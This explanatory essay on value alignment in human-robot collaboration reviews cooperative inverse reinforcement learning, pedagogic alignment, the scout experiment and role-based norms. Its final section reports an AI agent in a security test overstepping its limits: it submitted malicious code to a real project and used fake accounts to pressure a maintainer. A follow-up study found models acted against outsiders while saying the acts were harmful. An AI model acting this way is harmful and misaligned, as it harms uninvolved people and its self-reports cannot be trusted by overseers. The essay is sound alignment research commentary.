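We usually trust a stranger who helps us carry a table not to step on a guitar, mostly because of what we already know about people. Nearly everyone has owned things, broken things and been told off for it, and seeing the stranger carry the table well adds very little to that knowledge. A robot has no such background, so we should be less reassured when it carries the table equally well.

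### A robot that starts without the reward

One response is to make learning the person's reward part of the teamwork. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, a description of what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

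The robot learns what the person wants without adopting those desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The robot receives the same reward as the person throughout, which gives it a reason to learn the person's preferences and the person a reason to teach them.

In the paper's example, the person makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person slightly prefers staples, valuing them at 0.51 each against 0.49 for paperclips. If only the person's two items counted, their best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes people do what is best at the time will conclude that they prefer staples, probably strongly, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 1.00, which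 is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The most efficient way to do a job can be a bad way to show a robot what you want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with 500 randomly generated reward functions on a simulated map. A demonstrator who went straight to the most rewarding place taught the robot where that place was "but little else". A demonstrator who visited several good areas in order to teach left the robot with a better estimate of the reward on all three measures. In human-robot teams, the smooth, efficient work that scores well on fluency measures may therefore tell the robot the least about what its partner wants.

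A robot of this type would probably handle the guitar better. Suppose it assigns a 50 per cent chance to the person not minding damage at all and a 50 per cent chance to their minding it at 100 points an item. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot acts alone and can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability. The average penalty for damaging the guitar is 50 points, more than the 20 seconds the robot would save, so it goes through the garden. It would do this as long as it assigned at least a 20 per cent chance to the person minding.

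But the 20 per cent has to come from the robot's starting odds, which the designer sets, because trips along a clear hallway can't supply it. If the designer's set of possible rewards doesn't include damage, the robot gives no probability to damage mattering and drives over the guitar. With this method, the designer only has to decide whether damage might matter, which is much easier than deciding how much it matters, but somebody still has to think of the question.

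### Learning which recipe, and agreeing on the wrong one

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational human in this game with a noisily rational one who considers what the robot will infer. The robot expects the person to teach it. In one scenario, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person can't or won't say so, and waits instead of adding spinach.

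Say the robot is 80 per cent sure of salad, and people who want soup would wait 60 per cent of the time here, against 10 per cent for people who want salad. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of soup becomes

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.6.

A robot failed to work out that the person wanted soup when it interpreted their actions as if it already knew the recipe and needed no teaching.

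Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often a team would cook the right recipe out of four. The first column gives β, which sets how rational the person is.

| β | Robot that expects to be taught | Robot that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 24% |
| 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Perfectly rational | 100% | 71% |

This is a large improvement, but it comes from simulated people who behave as the model assumes. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, also from 2017, notes that nobody had yet evaluated the cooperative framework with human participants. The "value" the robot had to learn was also only which of four dishes to cook, and a robot could learn that without learning anything about the cook's other values, such as whether they cared about preventing a kitchen fire.

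Teaching can also depend on a convention, such as whether a person presses a blue button to ask for the blue object or the red one. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people tend to settle on whichever option stands out, and that robots will have to take this into account.

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, go a step further and have the simulated human estimate what the robot currently believes. When that estimate is right, the partners have something very like a shared mental model, since the person knows what the robot thinks they want. The robot may nevertheless be wrong about what they want. For it to find the true preference θ̂, the person's actions must keep telling θ̂ apart from every alternative θ:

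Σₜ log [P(aₜ | θ̂) / P(aₜ | θ)] → ∞.

Each action adds to the sum if it is more likely under the true preference than under the alternative. In a clear hallway, people carry the table the same way whether or not they mind damage, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the sum never grows.

In the simulations, more rational people learned the robot's beliefs faster but left it less sure of their true preference. Simulated people with a β of 10 learned the robot's beliefs after about 80 steps, compared with about 140 for those with a β of 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach the robot, which fits the demonstrator who went straight to the best place on the map. The study averaged only ten runs for each setting, so the exact ordering may not hold up.

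### What "value" meant in the scout game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, had 135 participants each command three simulated robot scouts looking for a safe path across an unfamiliar map. The scouts had four goals besides getting across: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting gold. The researchers gave each participant percentages showing how much each goal mattered, and the scouts had to work these out. In each round, every scout proposed a move and the participant accepted or rejected it.

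The scouts reasoned in the same way for everyone but explained more to some groups than to others. One group of 45 saw only the proposals. A second also saw a short reason, such as that a route was among the fastest. A third saw the proposals, the reason, and what the scout would give up, such as some exploration in order to save time.

Yuan and colleagues scored agreement by correlating the order of importance the scouts inferred for the goals with the true order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and guessing would give 0. Four goals form six pairs, so, ignoring ties, the scores translate roughly into the share of pairs the scouts ordered correctly.

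| Group | Correlation with the true order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% |
| Short reasons | 0.4 | 70% |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% |

Explanations clearly helped, and the scouts were close to their final level a quarter of the way through the game. That level was still modest, since even the best group's scouts had about one pair in four in the wrong order.

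The experiment also asked participants what they thought the scouts' priorities were. People who saw only the proposals got no better at this over the whole game (p = 0.78). People who received either kind of explanation did improve, and full explanations helped most. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to directly testing whether people can infer a robot's objectives from its behavior. The first group's results suggest that they can't, even after many rounds of watching and correcting the robot.

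People's trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, which may have made them easy to trust. A person's trust was a poor indicator of how well the scouts had understood them.

The paper calls this value alignment, and it goes further than matching plans because the scouts learned how to trade one goal off against another. But the participants were acting on percentages the researchers had given them a few minutes earlier, not on their own values. The four goals were also fixed, so a participant who thought the gold belonged to someone else had no way to say so. Yuan and colleagues say their work concerns the task-specific part of a mental model.

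### What convergence does support

Agreement on a task is still some evidence about a robot's values, because each choice the robot makes rules out reward functions that would have favoured a different one. If it takes a slower route to avoid a guitar, its owner can rule out a reward function that counts only travel time. A robot that works well with many different people must also be responding to something about them. Ten successes in different circumstances rule out many more reward functions than a hundred in the same hallway.

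The best-supported conclusion is that some of these robots respond to correction within the task. The cooking robot in the simulations gave up its belief about the salad, the scouts changed their priorities when people rejected their proposals, and HERB yielded to people who persisted.

Some of these corrections are more fundamental than others. HERB revised its estimate of its partner, but its reward for turning the table clockwise stayed at 20 points, so it would push a new partner the same way. The scouts, however, revised their goals. Someone watching a single run would see a robot give way in both cases.

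Correction also works only on what the designer has made adjustable. Enough rejections could teach a scout that time matters more than gold, but they could never teach it to leave other people's property alone, because that was not one of its four goals.

How the partners came to agree also matters. A robot penalized for disagreement scores higher when its partner stops objecting, whether the partner was persuaded or gave up. Çögenli (2026), in *Socioduality*, makes the general point that exchanges between a person and an AI can reach the same result through acceptance, repair or resistance, and that you can't tell which from the result alone.

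### Is the goal plus the role enough?

So far the standard has been whether the robot's objectives match what people value. That standard may be too demanding. People who hire furniture movers don't usually check whether the movers share their views on family or religion. They expect the movers to get the table into the next room and to behave as movers should, which means not breaking things, not opening drawers, and stopping when the customer tells them to.

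In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that human preferences are the wrong target for alignment, partly because they don't capture everything people value and partly because different people's preferences conflict. They propose that an AI system should instead meet normative standards that suit its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. On this view, a robot that helps carry a table might only need to be aligned with the goal of the task and the norms of a mover.

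Norms can protect the owner of the guitar, who may not be the person at the other end of the table and whose preferences the robot never observes. People can also write norms down and argue about them. A norm is easier to check than a hidden reward function, since an inspector can test whether a robot respects belongings by putting some in its way. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* proposes a similar design, in which human values and social norms limit what the robot may do while it pursues its task.

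However, norms need interpreting. A robot that treats "Never damage belongings" as an absolute limit will make an hour's detour to avoid a paper cup. If the norm adds "within reason", the robot must weigh the cup against the hour, which requires the weights that the norm was supposed to replace. A human mover fills such gaps with common sense about what people care about. Wider roles have more gaps, and a household robot that cooks, cleans and minds a child has a very wide role.

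The role view seems right for a robot with a narrow job in a place its designers know well, and requiring the robot to share its owner's values would add little. But we still can't infer from good teamwork that a robot will behave well elsewhere, because the experiments with tables, bottles and soup tested neither values nor a role's norms towards other people.

### An agent that acted against outsiders

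An AI system can pursue its assigned goal while disregarding the limits of its role, as a software agent did in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the agent involved real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

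According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The model was working towards the goal the testers had set, but it broke one of the most basic norms of a security tester's job, which is to leave everyone outside the test alone.

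One possible excuse is that the agent misunderstood the situation, since it often reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation and adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. The model kept attacking, even though it frequently said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models tested showed this kind of gap between their answers and their actions.

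That means we can't solve the problem of the two robots by simply asking each one whether it would drive over a guitar. Yuan and colleagues' scouts helped people by explaining themselves, but their explanations came from the same estimates that guided their moves. A language model's answers have no such guaranteed connection to what it does in the middle of a long job.
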